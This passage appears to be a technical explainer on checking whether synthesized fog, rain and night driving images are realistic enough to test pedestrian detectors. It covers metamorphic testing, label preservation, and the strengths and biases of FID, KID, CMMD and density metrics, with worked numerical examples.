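# Measuring the realism of synthesized driving images used to test perception networks

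## What a realism check on a test image must establish

A perception network is a neural network that takes images from a car's camera and outputs boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, a class for every pixel, or sometimes a steering angle for the driving software to use. Engineers want to test such networks in fog, heavy rain, snow and darkness. Photographs of those conditions are scarce, and photographs that combine them with a dangerous situation are scarcer, so testers use a generative model to change a clear-day photograph to show fog or night, then run the network on the result. A realism check is any procedure, by computer or by eye, for deciding whether the altered image can be used in place of a real photograph.

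Suppose a camera behind a windshield photographs a street at noon in clear weather, with a woman stepping off the curb about thirty meters ahead. The network under test, a pedestrian detector, draws a box around her. A generative model then turns this photograph (the source image) into a foggy one (the follow-up image), and the detector draws no box on the foggy version. The tester wants to report this as a fault in the detector.

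### Testing without a labeled answer

A tester normally compares a program's output with a known correct answer, which comes from what software engineers call an oracle. The foggy image has no oracle because nobody has labeled it, and labeling thousands of generated images by hand would cancel much of the savings from generating them.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around the same gap in ordinary programs. For example, a program that computes the shortest route between two points in a large road network might return a distance of 34, which is hard to confirm. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*, so the tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a bug without knowing the true distance. The routine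 has changed little since. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), the tester still runs the source cases, builds follow-up cases from a relation, and runs those too.

The rule that links the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. In general form it reads

p(f(i)) = g(p(i)),

where p is the program, i the input, f the change to the input and g the change that ought to follow in the output. For the sine function, f and g can both be a change of sign. For the fog example f adds fog and g does nothing, because the woman is still there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, used this second kind of relation for networks that predict steering angles, since a road bends the same way in rain as in sunshine. Exact equality would be too strict, so they allowed an error bound ε and counted the images on which the angle moved by more than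 ε. Other relations require the output to change. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, extract theirs from traffic rules with language models: add a red light at an intersection, and the car should slow down.

This reasoning is weaker when applied to images. It is a mathematical fact that swapping the endpoints leaves the distance unchanged, but the image test only assumes that the generative model leaves the pedestrian unchanged, and the verdict on the detector depends entirely on that assumption.

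### How the fog gets into the picture

Image translation turns an image of one kind into an image of another. For years the usual tool was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images, a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compare two well-known designs that differ in the data they need. Pix2pix learns from paired data, where every training image has a counterpart showing the same scene in the other style, and training penalizes the generator for pixel differences from that counterpart. CycleGAN needs only two unpaired sets of images, such as clear streets and foggy streets. To make up for the missing counterparts, it trains a second generator to translate images back and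 requires the result to roughly match the original. Testers who synthesize weather mostly have to use unpaired data, because they cannot photograph the same street with the same traffic in both clear weather and fog.

Training a diffusion model adds random noise to images step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and applies the steps it learned. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to steer this process, ControlNet, which attaches an auxiliary network to a frozen diffusion model and feeds it a guide such as a map of where road, cars and people should go. Current image editors also accept plain-language requests, such as one for heavy rain and wet road surfaces.

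Pairing also affects how the tester judges the result. If the images are paired, meaning that each synthesized image has a real counterpart showing the same scene from the same viewpoint, the tester can compare the two directly. Otherwise, the tester compares the synthesized images with a reference set, such as a few thousand real fog photographs of other streets. Comparing raw pixels doesn't work here, because two foggy photographs of different streets differ almost everywhere. Testers therefore use a pretrained feature network, such as Inception, VGGNet or CLIP, to turn each image into a vector, and then measure distances between the vectors.

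### What else could explain the missing box

Synthesized fog may not resemble real fog. Zhang and colleagues objected that foggy scenes from DeepTest, an earlier test generator, looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with a smoke texture, whereas the density of real fog varies with depth. If an image puts as much haze in front of a woman thirty meters away as in front of buildings three hundred meters away, a detector that fails on it has failed on something no camera would record.

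The generator may also have erased a pedestrian who was in the original photograph. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) explains why unpaired adversarial training encourages this. Suppose people appear in 60 of every 100 clear-day photographs but in only 20 of every 100 real fog photographs, because fewer people walk in fog. The discriminator can then distinguish generated fog from real fog partly by how often people appear, so training pushes the generator to remove people until the frequencies match. The paper studied translation from video-game streets to photographs of German cities. The game had more sky and the photographs had more vegetation, and the generator turned patches of sky into trees in images that still looked reasonable.

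Diffusion-based editors have a similar fault. When Liang and colleagues used one to add a group of pedestrians to a road, it removed some trees to make room. They kept the test because they judged the trees irrelevant to it. That reason would not apply if the editor had removed a pedestrian.

CycleGAN's round trip does not guarantee that a woman in the original image stays visible in the translated one, because the second generator could restore her from a trace too faint to see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although the map showed plain gray there. The first generator had encoded the dots in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern. Noise of about 3 levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of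 noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

This gives a third possible explanation for the missing box, which is that the detector reacts to a generator artifact that people cannot see. The evidence is indirect, because Chu and colleagues worked with maps, and the network that read the hidden pattern had trained together with the network that wrote it. A pedestrian detector has had no such training and may well not respond to it. But the experiment does show that an image can look clean to a person and still contain something a network could pick up.

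### Five questions instead of one

A tester who wants to exclude these explanations has five things to find out.

1. Does the set of synthesized images as a whole resemble a set of real ones? The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between two sets of feature vectors, addresses this.
2. Is this one image unusual, compared with the reference set or with the network's training images? Out-of-distribution scores address this, and so do validators, which accept or reject an image automatically.
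3. Does the image look real to people?
4. Does the correct answer for the source image still hold for the follow-up image?
5. Does the network respond as it would to a real photograph of the same scene? With paired images a tester can measure this as output agreement.

It would be convenient if a good result on one of these carried over to the rest. It doesn't.

The distance between a synthesized set and a real one can improve even as the labels stop matching the images. In the example of the vanishing pedestrians, the synthesized set comes closer to the real fog set as people disappear from it. Jia and colleagues criticize FID specifically for this. A set score also does not establish whether a single image is realistic. *TestifAI* (2026), which scores altered images with the Kernel Inception Distance, a close relative of FID, shows inputs with equal scores, some plausible and others unrecognizable.

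A realism check can wrongly reject a real image because it is unusual, as a photograph of a rare event is. It can also accept an invalid image. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran two validators on 20 object images from one generator, and both validators accepted all 20. Pairs of human assessors agreed on only ten of those images, and they rejected four of the ten because they showed nothing that belonged to the task.

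People can judge an image's realism, validity and label preservation separately. Realism is how far the image could pass for one that a real camera took in the stated conditions. Validity, as Riccio and Tonella define it, is whether a person can confidently recognize the image as belonging to the task and label it. They note that a digitally altered dog can look absurd, and therefore unrealistic, but still be valid because people recognize it as an animal. Label preservation is whether the label a person would now give matches the source image's label. In Riccio and Tonella's clearest example, which uses house numbers, one generator started from the digit 5. Human assessors accepted 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5.

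That figure is so low partly because of how testers collect failures. The generators in the study kept only images for which the classifier's answer differed from the expected label. If a 5 has become a 1, a classifier that correctly answers 1 is counted as a failure. The same selection affects fog images. Suppose a generator erases the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 images, and the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 20 of the other 980. Erasure then affects only 2% of the images but accounts for half of the reported failures. A realism check must therefore establish the generator's error rate among the reported failures, because that rate can be high even when the rate across all images is low.

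Realism and label preservation can conflict. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used simple rule-based filters and generative editors to add fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day driving photographs, then had three vision-language models accept or reject the results. Of the rejections for one filter library, 97.5% were for unrealistic appearance alone. The generative editors did far better overall, but for two of the best, most of the remaining rejections (74.0% and 66.7%) were for altered scene content alone. The exact rates deserve some caution because the judges were models rather than people. Still, the pattern follows from how the tools work, since a filter that only lowers contrast cannot delete a pedestrian. The judges accepted only 93.3% of genuine photographs taken in rain and 91.7%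 of those taken in snow, so a rejection does not prove that an image is synthetic.

Real fog hides people, so a generated image may be flawlessly realistic even if its fog is so dense that no human viewer can find the woman. In that case, the detector may be right not to report her. Ruck and colleagues told their judges to excuse the loss of anything the weather would naturally obscure. That rule is sensible for judging an editor but wrong for a test in which the box should stay. A tester needs someone to confirm that the pedestrian is still visible in the foggy image.

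Finally, how realistic an image looks does not determine whether the network responds to it as it would to a real one. A crude gray veil that nobody would mistake for fog might still reduce the contrast around the woman by the right amount, so that the detector misses her as it would in real fog. Lambertenghi and Stocco compared 13 established image-quality metrics with the behavior of driving networks on paired images and found no consistent match.

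### DeepRoad: generated weather with an input check

DeepRoad (2018) was an early attempt to combine generated weather with an automatic check on images in one framework. Zhang and colleagues generated the weather with UNIT, a GAN-based translator that learns from unpaired images. They trained it on sunny highway frames and on 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain, then compared the steering angles that three open-source driving networks predicted for the original and translated images.

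For the network called Autumn, generated rain produced 5,279 inconsistent angles at an error bound of 10° and the same number at 20°, 30° and 40°, so every one of those angles had moved by more than 40°. The other two networks' counts in rain fell from 710 to 71 and from 656 to 0 over the same range. Autumn may be brittle in rain, or it may have reacted to something in the generated frames that real rain lacks. Nobody can tell which without photographs of the same road in real rain.

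An earlier version of the work, which Zhang and colleagues posted in February 2018, had the generator and the steering relation but no input check. The published check uses VGGNet to extract content and style features from an image. The style features are correlations between feature maps, which capture texture. The check compresses both kinds of features to a few dimensions and averages the distances to the nearest images in a sample of the driving network's training data. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system makes no prediction for the image.

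All of those training images were sunny, and Zhang and colleagues tested the check only on real photographs, not on their own generator's output. At a threshold of 2.5, it rejected 100% of the real rain images, 85% of the real snow images and 21% of the real sunny ones. That is a fair result for the check's stated purpose, which is to warn a driver that the network is outside familiar conditions. It would be the wrong result for a realism check, because the rejected rain images were real. Zhang and colleagues offered sample pictures for readers to judge the realism of the generated weather, and conceded that they had no good standard for it and that trees or cars might be missing.

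The problem with a distance-based realism check lies more in the choice of comparison images than in the calculation. Suppose a synthesized image is meant to show a woman at the curb of a foggy street. It would fail a comparison with sunny training images however realistic the fog was. Comparing it with real fog photographs would give some indication of how closely it resembles fog, but would not establish whether the woman is in the image.

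## Computing the Fréchet Inception Distance on driving images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 for judging GANs, is the usual way to compare a set of synthesized fog images with real fog photographs. It is zero if the feature vectors of the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and it grows as these statistics differ more, so lower is better.

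### From two sets of images to one number

The tester first chooses a reference set, ideally photographs of fog taken with a similar camera on similar roads. The set should exclude any photographs used to train the generator, since a generator that copied them would score well.

The next step is to resize the images, because Inception-v3, the feature network behind FID, normally takes a square image of 299 by 299 pixels and a driving camera produces a wide frame. Squeezing a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels into the square would shrink a pedestrian 17 pixels wide and 57 tall to about 4 by 24. Cropping to the central square first would keep the pedestrian's proportions but discard 44% of the frame, including much of the sidewalks. Either choice is defensible as long as it is the same for both sets of images.

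Inception-v3 is a classifier trained to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The tester ignores the class it predicts for an image and uses the 2,048 numbers in the layer just before the prediction as the image's feature vector.

The tester then summarizes each set. The mean μr of the reference set is the average of its feature vectors, a list of 2,048 numbers. The covariance matrix Σr is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the deviations of features i and j from their means, so the diagonal holds each feature's variance and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. The synthesized set has its own mean μs and covariance matrix Σs. The last step is the formula:

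FID = ‖μr − μs‖² + Tr(Σr + Σs − 2(ΣrΣs)^½)

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and (ΣrΣs)^½ is the matrix that gives ΣrΣs when multiplied by itself.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. It treats each set of images as a cloud of points in feature space with a Gaussian distribution. FID is then the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other.

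### A worked example with one feature

Suppose the network produced one feature instead of 2,048. Each mean is then a single number m, each covariance matrix is a single variance s², and the trace term becomes sr² + ss² − 2·sr·ss. The formula shrinks to

FID = (mr − ms)² + (sr − ss)²,

the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Let the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Generator A matches this distribution on 95% of its images, but the other 5% are broken and have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Its overall output has mean 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and variance 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 3² = 1.4275, so its standard deviation is about 1.195. The FID is therefore 0.15² + 0.195², or about 0.06.

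Generator B has no broken images. It shifts every image by 0.3, perhaps by making each one slightly brighter, and this shift is harmless for the test. Its FID is 0.3² = 0.09.

Generator A has the better score, although it ruins 5% of its images. It would score as badly as generator B only if it ruined more than 6%. Like the erased pedestrians, the ruined images could account for most of the reported faults.

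### Which real images to compare with

In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) added weather effects to 1,820 daytime photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They used optical models and estimated depth instead of a GAN, and made the fog in five intensities. Compared with clear BDD100K photographs, images with the thinnest fog had an FID of 58.1 and those with the thickest had 109.4. Because the reference photographs are clear, images with hardly any fog get the best scores, so this comparison measures how much the images have changed rather than whether they look like fog.

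The same five sets had FIDs between 111.3 and 155.5 against 1,800 real fog photographs from ACDC, a collection of driving images in adverse conditions. ACDC also contains clear photographs of the same scenes, which had an FID of only 92.7 against the foggy ones. These clear photographs were closer to the real fog than any of the synthetic sets because they came from the same collection, so much of the distance between the synthetic fog and ACDC must come from differences in cameras and roads.

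A tester can partly correct for this by also computing FID for the unaltered source images. Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, did so for 1,586 photographs of building sites, with reference sets that include the driving dataset ACDC. The photographs' FID against real night images fell from 282.2 before alteration to 191.4 after translation to night. This is a large improvement, though an unknown share of the remaining 191.4 comes from comparing building sites with streets.

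Their results for rain depended on the reference set:

| Images compared with real rain | ACDC | WeatherBench | WeatherNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered source images | 199.3 | 244.3 | 159.4 |
| Synthetic light rain | 192.2 | 237.1 | 153.1 |
| Synthetic heavy rain | 237.6 | 235.8 | 178.2 |

Heavy rain scored worse than no rain when compared with ACDC and WeatherNet, but the best of the three when compared with WeatherBench. Similarly, the heaviest fog was the closest to real fog in WeatherBench and WeatherNet but the farthest from it in ACDC. The collections probably contain weather of different strengths. A tester with only one collection would not have noticed the disagreement.

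Knowing what FID real images would get also helps in judging the score of synthetic ones. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) splits a set of real photographs with raindrops into two halves and adds synthetic drops to the clean counterparts of the first half. Compared with the second half, the synthetic images had an FID of 34.03 and the real first half had 33.28. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) likewise sets aside 4,585 real lane images for a real-to-real comparison, alongside its scores for simulator images before and after translation.

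This baseline matters even more when comparing two weather conditions. *Vision in adverse weather* (2022) reports an FID of 83.56 for racing images turned to night and 138.39 for images with water droplets, and infers that the synthetic night images are more realistic. But each FID is computed against a different reference set. If real droplet photographs vary more than real night photographs, even perfect synthetic droplets would score worse.

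### How many images the estimate needs

Two random samples of real photographs from the same source never have exactly the same mean feature values. The formula squares each difference, so chance differences across the 2,048 features add up rather than cancel. The covariance matrices are even harder to estimate because each has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A set of 500 images can vary in at most 499 independent directions of feature space, so its estimated variation in the other 1,549 is zero, which is surely wrong.

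*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows the size of the resulting bias in several comparisons of real images with other real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A perfect estimate would be zero in each case.

| Images in each set | FID between two real sets |
|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 |
| 512 | 76.0 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 |
| 25,000 | 2.0 |

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) needed more than 20,000 images to estimate one generator's FID reliably. Sets of real road photographs taken in bad weather are rarely that large. Assion and colleagues, comparing real weather conditions, had only 43 fog images from BDD100K and left the FID entries for fog blank. Even ACDC's fog photographs had an FID of 58.8 when compared with one another.

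Using the same number of images for every generator solves only part of the problem. As Jayasumana and colleagues report, Chong and Forsyth showed that the bias also depends on the generator, so changing the sample size can reverse the ranking of two generators. Their correction computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite sample, which removes the bias but not FID's other weaknesses.

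FID can also miss a lack of variety when the image sets are small. Chen took sets of 200 feature vectors from real images and pulled the vectors toward their average, to imitate a generator whose images become more uniform. FID was higher, meaning worse, for the severely shrunken set in only 27 of 100 comparisons with a mildly shrunken one. A generator that adds the same haze to every street could therefore get a better score than it should.

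### What resizing, Inception and the Gaussian formula leave out

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu found that resizing and compression alone can change FID considerably, and Jayasumana and colleagues follow their advice to smooth an image before shrinking it. Without smoothing, fine detail such as rain streaks can turn into jagged patterns or vanish, depending on the software. Even with smoothing, synthesized driving images have often been processed differently from real ones. For example, the night translator that Duong and colleagues used works at 512 by 512 pixels and then enlarges its output to the original size. Any blur from the enlargement counts toward the distance from real night photographs, although it has nothing to do with darkness.

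The features are also a limitation because they are learned from ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one prominent object, whereas a street scene contains dozens. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, point out that training for recognition teaches a network to disregard texture and sharpness, because blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label. People notice bad images by their texture and sharpness. Most such networks also average their features over all positions in the image. Inception averages over an 8-by-8 grid, so a change confined to one cell has a weight of one in 64, and the disappearance of a distant pedestrian may hardly alter the feature vector.

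Finally, the formula assumes that both sets of feature vectors are Gaussian, because it uses only their means and covariances. Suppose the density of real fog follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a generator produces only light fog at −1 and heavy fog at +1, equally often. The generator's output has the same mean and standard deviation as real fog, so its FID is exactly zero, even though it never produces the medium fog that is most common in reality.

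The assumption that Inception features follow a Gaussian distribution is false for ordinary photographs. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all three rejected the assumption. The same tests also rejected it for CLIP features.

### Kernel distances and other feature networks

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps the Inception features but does without means and covariance matrices. It compares images in pairs. A kernel k is a function that gives a similarity for two feature vectors, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets is

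MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are vectors of two different real images, y and y′ are vectors of two different synthesized images, and E stands for the average over all such pairs. If the two sets have the same distribution, pairs within a set are on average just as similar as pairs across sets, and the result is zero. KID uses the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y/2048 + 1)³, in which x·y is the sum of the products of matching features.

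KID corrects FID's small-sample bias. For two sets of 2,500 real CIFAR-10 images, Chen obtained an FID of 19.5 and a KID of about 0.0001. Chance errors in KID can be positive or negative, so an estimate can come out slightly below zero. Using KID can also change the conclusion. For Duong and colleagues' heavy-rain images, FID against WeatherBench improved slightly, but KID rose from 0.116 to 0.140. By KID, the heavy-rain images were worse than the unaltered photographs against all three collections.

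CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues propose as a replacement for FID, also replaces the Inception features. It uses features from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) with σ = 10. They multiply the result by 1,000 to make it readable. CMMD doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, and it gives consistent values with small sets of images. In one experiment, they encoded generated images as grids of codes, replaced each code at random with a probability of 20%, and decoded the grids. The resulting images were obviously damaged, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. In a separate comparison of two generators, human raters' judgments also contradicted FID's ranking.

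The one-feature example shows how much depends on the kernel. Applied to the two generators from before, the three formulas give:

| Distance from the real images | A: 5% broken | B: all shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| KID's cubic kernel | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 10, times 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Cubing gives extreme values a large weight, so KID's kernel correctly scores generator A as worse than B. The Gaussian kernel scores A as far better. MMD can understate defects when only a few images are broken. If a fraction ε of the images is broken and the rest are perfect, MMD² equals ε² times its value for the broken images alone. At 5%, that is 1/400 of the value. KID may also fail with real images, because its kernel averages over 2,048 features before cubing, so a defect that affects only a few of them would have little weight.

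The weather images of Assion and colleagues can be used to compare FID and CMMD on driving scenes. Assion and colleagues scored every synthetic set against ACDC's real fog images. They also trained a weather classifier on internet photographs and ran it on 800 images from each set. Each synthetic row below covers five intensities.

| Images compared with real ACDC fog | FID | CMMD | Classified as fog, out of 800 |
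|---|---|---|---|
| Real clear ACDC photographs | 92.7 | 2.26 | – |
| Synthetic rain streaks | 102.9–106.6 | 3.85–4.00 | 240–567 |
| Synthetic overcast sky, no fog | 106.2–110.9 | 4.82–4.88 | 40–53 |
| Synthetic wet street, some with drops on the lens | 110.3–126.3 | 3.64–4.09 | 26–117 |
| Synthetic dense fog | 111.3–155.5 | 3.92–4.28 | 289–797 |

By FID, every overcast set and every set with rain streaks is closer to real fog than any of the synthetic fog sets. CMMD reverses the order of overcast and fog, which matches the classifier's results and counts in CMMD's favor. But CMMD's better features and kernel have not solved the problem of the reference set. The synthetic set with the lowest CMMD, 3.64, shows wet streets and lens droplets, and the classifier assigned only 26 of its 800 images to fog. Real clear photographs from ACDC are again closer to real fog than every synthetic set.

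Another option is to keep the Fréchet formula and replace Inception with CLIP or with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. This removes the dependence on ImageNet classes, but the tester must still estimate covariance matrices and rely on the Gaussian assumption. The distances also have very different scales, so a value from DINOv2 can't be compared directly with one from Inception. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) divide each distance by the distance that held-out real photographs get with the same network. Real photographs then score 1 with every network, and the ratios from six networks can be averaged.

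All these variants still reduce each image to a single vector. Jia, Luo and colleagues instead turn each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, and compare how often each code, and each pair of neighboring codes, occurs in the two image sets. This makes local defects more likely to show up in the comparison. Jia, Luo and colleagues also dispute that a kernel distance can safely replace FID, because its power to detect a difference depends on σ, whereas Jayasumana and colleagues found that σ had little effect on their overall trends. Both groups used general image collections, so it would be sensible to try several values of σ on driving images.

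### Better images with a higher distance, and the reverse

In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved individual images, as scored by ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. As the images improved, FID fell when measured against two collections of face photographs but rose against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which cover a wide range of subjects. This dependence on the reference set remained when they used KID or DINOv2 features.

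Their explanation is that a varied reference set makes FID depend more on how much of the real variety the generated images cover, and less on how faithful each image is. For one of the face collections, fidelity accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and coverage for almost none. For COCO, coverage accounted for 83% and fidelity for 68% (the two overlap). Frames from a forward-facing car camera resemble one another more than COCO photographs do, so a driving reference set might behave more like the faces. This is a guess, because none of the six collections in the study contained driving images.

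Lee and Kim studied the COCO case by splitting FID into parts along different directions in feature space, which is possible because FID is an average squared distance of travel. One direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID as the number of steps grew. They compared this direction with 24 photographic concepts and found that it ran mainly from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. With more steps, the generated images moved away from COCO's cluttered scenes toward simpler compositions. FID therefore rose largely because the content of the images changed, even though the individual images got better. Applying the same method to a fog set might separate differences in haze from differences in roadside scenery.

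The opposite test is to lower FID on purpose, which Yang and colleagues did by training an image generator directly on the Fréchet distance. Training with Inception features reduced its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, below the 1.68 of real validation photographs. Its images looked better than before, but the versions trained on DINOv2 and two other modern networks produced objects with better structure, even though their FIDs of between 4.89 and 7.71 were worse than the original generator's. When the group used Inception features to turn a 50-step generator into a one-step generator, FID improved from 2.59 to 0.77, while the average ratio over six networks worsened from 10.73 to 12.86.

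Chen went further and used no generator, instead adjusting the pixels of 512 random-noise images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 that 512 real photographs scored against the same reference. KID did not reveal the problem either. No ordinary fog generator would produce such images by accident, but a tester who tunes a generator or selects its output by FID is also optimizing for the score.

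### What a tester may conclude from an FID value

FID is most useful for comparing versions of a generator using the same source images, reference set, number of images and resizing method. If a fog set has a lower FID than its unaltered source images, the tester can conclude that the alteration brought the set closer to the reference fog photographs in Inception's features. If its FID is also near that of a second set of real fog photographs, the remaining difference is small by this measure. The tester needs these comparison values to draw either conclusion from an FID such as 111.

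The difference between two sets may still be due to chance. To check, the tester can pool the two sets, randomly divide the pool into two new sets many times, and recompute the distance each time. If random divisions often give a distance as large as the original, the tester has no evidence of a difference. Chen applies this test to FID, KID and a new measure called ZID.

A low distance can also help in choosing training data. Assion and colleagues fine-tuned a segmentation network separately on each of their 35 synthetic sets and tested it on ACDC's real rain photographs. The network tended to do better when the set's FID to real rain was lower, with a correlation of −0.77 (−0.53 for CMMD). Training can tolerate a few bad images in a large set, but each bad image in a test may lead to a false report of a fault.

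For that reason a tester would like to accept or reject images one at a time, but FID cannot do this because a single image has no covariance matrix. Lambertenghi and Stocco class FID with KID as a measure of a translation model's whole output. The tester might instead remove one image at a time and see whether FID improves, but this can leave broken images in the set. In the single-feature example, suppose the good synthesized images have the right mean of 0 but vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Their FID is 0.04. If about 4.3% of the set is then made up of broken images, half at −3 and half at +3, the standard deviation rises to 1 and FID falls to zero. Removing the broken images would make the score worse, so a tester who filtered by FID would keep them.

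## Scoring images by density and distance from the training data

A tester who accepts or rejects test images one at a time needs a score for each image. Density is one candidate, but the word has two meanings in this field. It can mean the number of real images near a synthesized one in feature space or the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns against confusing the two.

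### Counting real neighbors

The neighbor count derives from two older measures, precision and recall for image sets, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues defined them in 2019. The tester turns all images into feature vectors and draws a ball around each real one, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbor. Precision is the share of synthesized images that lie inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the synthesized images.

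An unusual real image has distant neighbors and therefore a huge ball, and any synthesized image that lands in it counts as realistic. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, responded by counting how many balls contain each synthesized image. For N real images xᵢ with ball radii rᵢ and M synthesized images yⱼ, they define

density = (1/kM) · Σⱼ (number of i with ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ rᵢ)

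coverage = (1/N) · (number of i with ‖yⱼ − xᵢ‖ ≤ rᵢ for at least one j).

Density measures how concentrated the synthesized images are in regions where real images are common, and coverage measures how much of the variety in the real images they reproduce.

Suppose a single feature records how thick the fog is. Five real photographs lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on this line, and four synthesized images lie at 2.5, 8, 9 and 12. With k = 2, the balls are:

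| Real photograph | Ball | Synthesized images inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | none |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | none |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 to 18 | 2.5, 8, 9, 12 |

Precision is 1 because the ball of the lone photograph at 10 contains every synthesized image. Recall is also 1. The synthesized image at 2.5 is so far from its synthesized neighbors that its ball stretches from −4 to 9 and contains all the ordinary photographs, and the balls of the other synthesized images contain the photograph at 10. Density is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/(2 × 4) = 0.75, and coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. These lower values describe the data better, since three of the four synthesized images have only one real photograph near them.

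If the real and synthesized images come from the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1, whatever features are used. Expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ for large sets of equal size. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 and 10,000 images per set, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969. The sets should be the same size because adding synthesized images automatically raises coverage. By their exact formula, 4,000 synthesized images compared with 400 real ones would have an expected coverage above 0.9999 if the distributions matched, which makes a moderate lack of variety hard to notice.

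Density can exceed 1, so a higher value is not always better. A generator that produces only the most common kind of fog would score above 1 while missing the other kinds. Density is also noisy in small sets. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) compared identical Gaussian distributions and found that density estimates were far off and varied widely at 10,000 samples or fewer. Most collections of real fog images are smaller than that.

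A more basic objection is that density and coverage register only whether an image is inside a ball, not how far away it is. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, encoded 5,000 photographs with an image model, added noise to the codes, and decoded them. As the noise increased and the pictures became visibly corrupted, density fell only from 1.21 to 1.18 and coverage from 1.00 to 0.99. The test was hard for density because the reference set contained the original of every corrupted picture, so each picture could stay inside its original's ball. A tester who compared foggy images with their clear source images would have the same problem. Vashist and colleagues propose measuring the distance from each synthesized image to its nearest real one instead. The average distance rose steadily with the noise, from 31.38 to 34.96.

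Each image has its own distance and ball count. In the example, the image at 2.5 lies in three balls and the image at 12 lies in only one, so a tester could send the second for inspection. But there may be nothing wrong with it, since it is near a real photograph of unusually thick fog and there are few such photographs to compare it with.

### Likelihood, and why foreign images can score higher

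The other kind of density comes from a generative model that assigns a probability density to every possible image. The tester trains the model on real images, computes the log-likelihood of a new image, and treats a low value as a sign that the image is unlike the training images.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that a generative model can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data than to new images resembling it. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode one pixel value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers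 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image on average, although the training data contained none. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, two other kinds of generative model, showed the same reversal. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help.

The explanation is easiest to see with a simple model. Let it be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of D dimensions. Data with mean 0 and variance s² then have an average log-likelihood of

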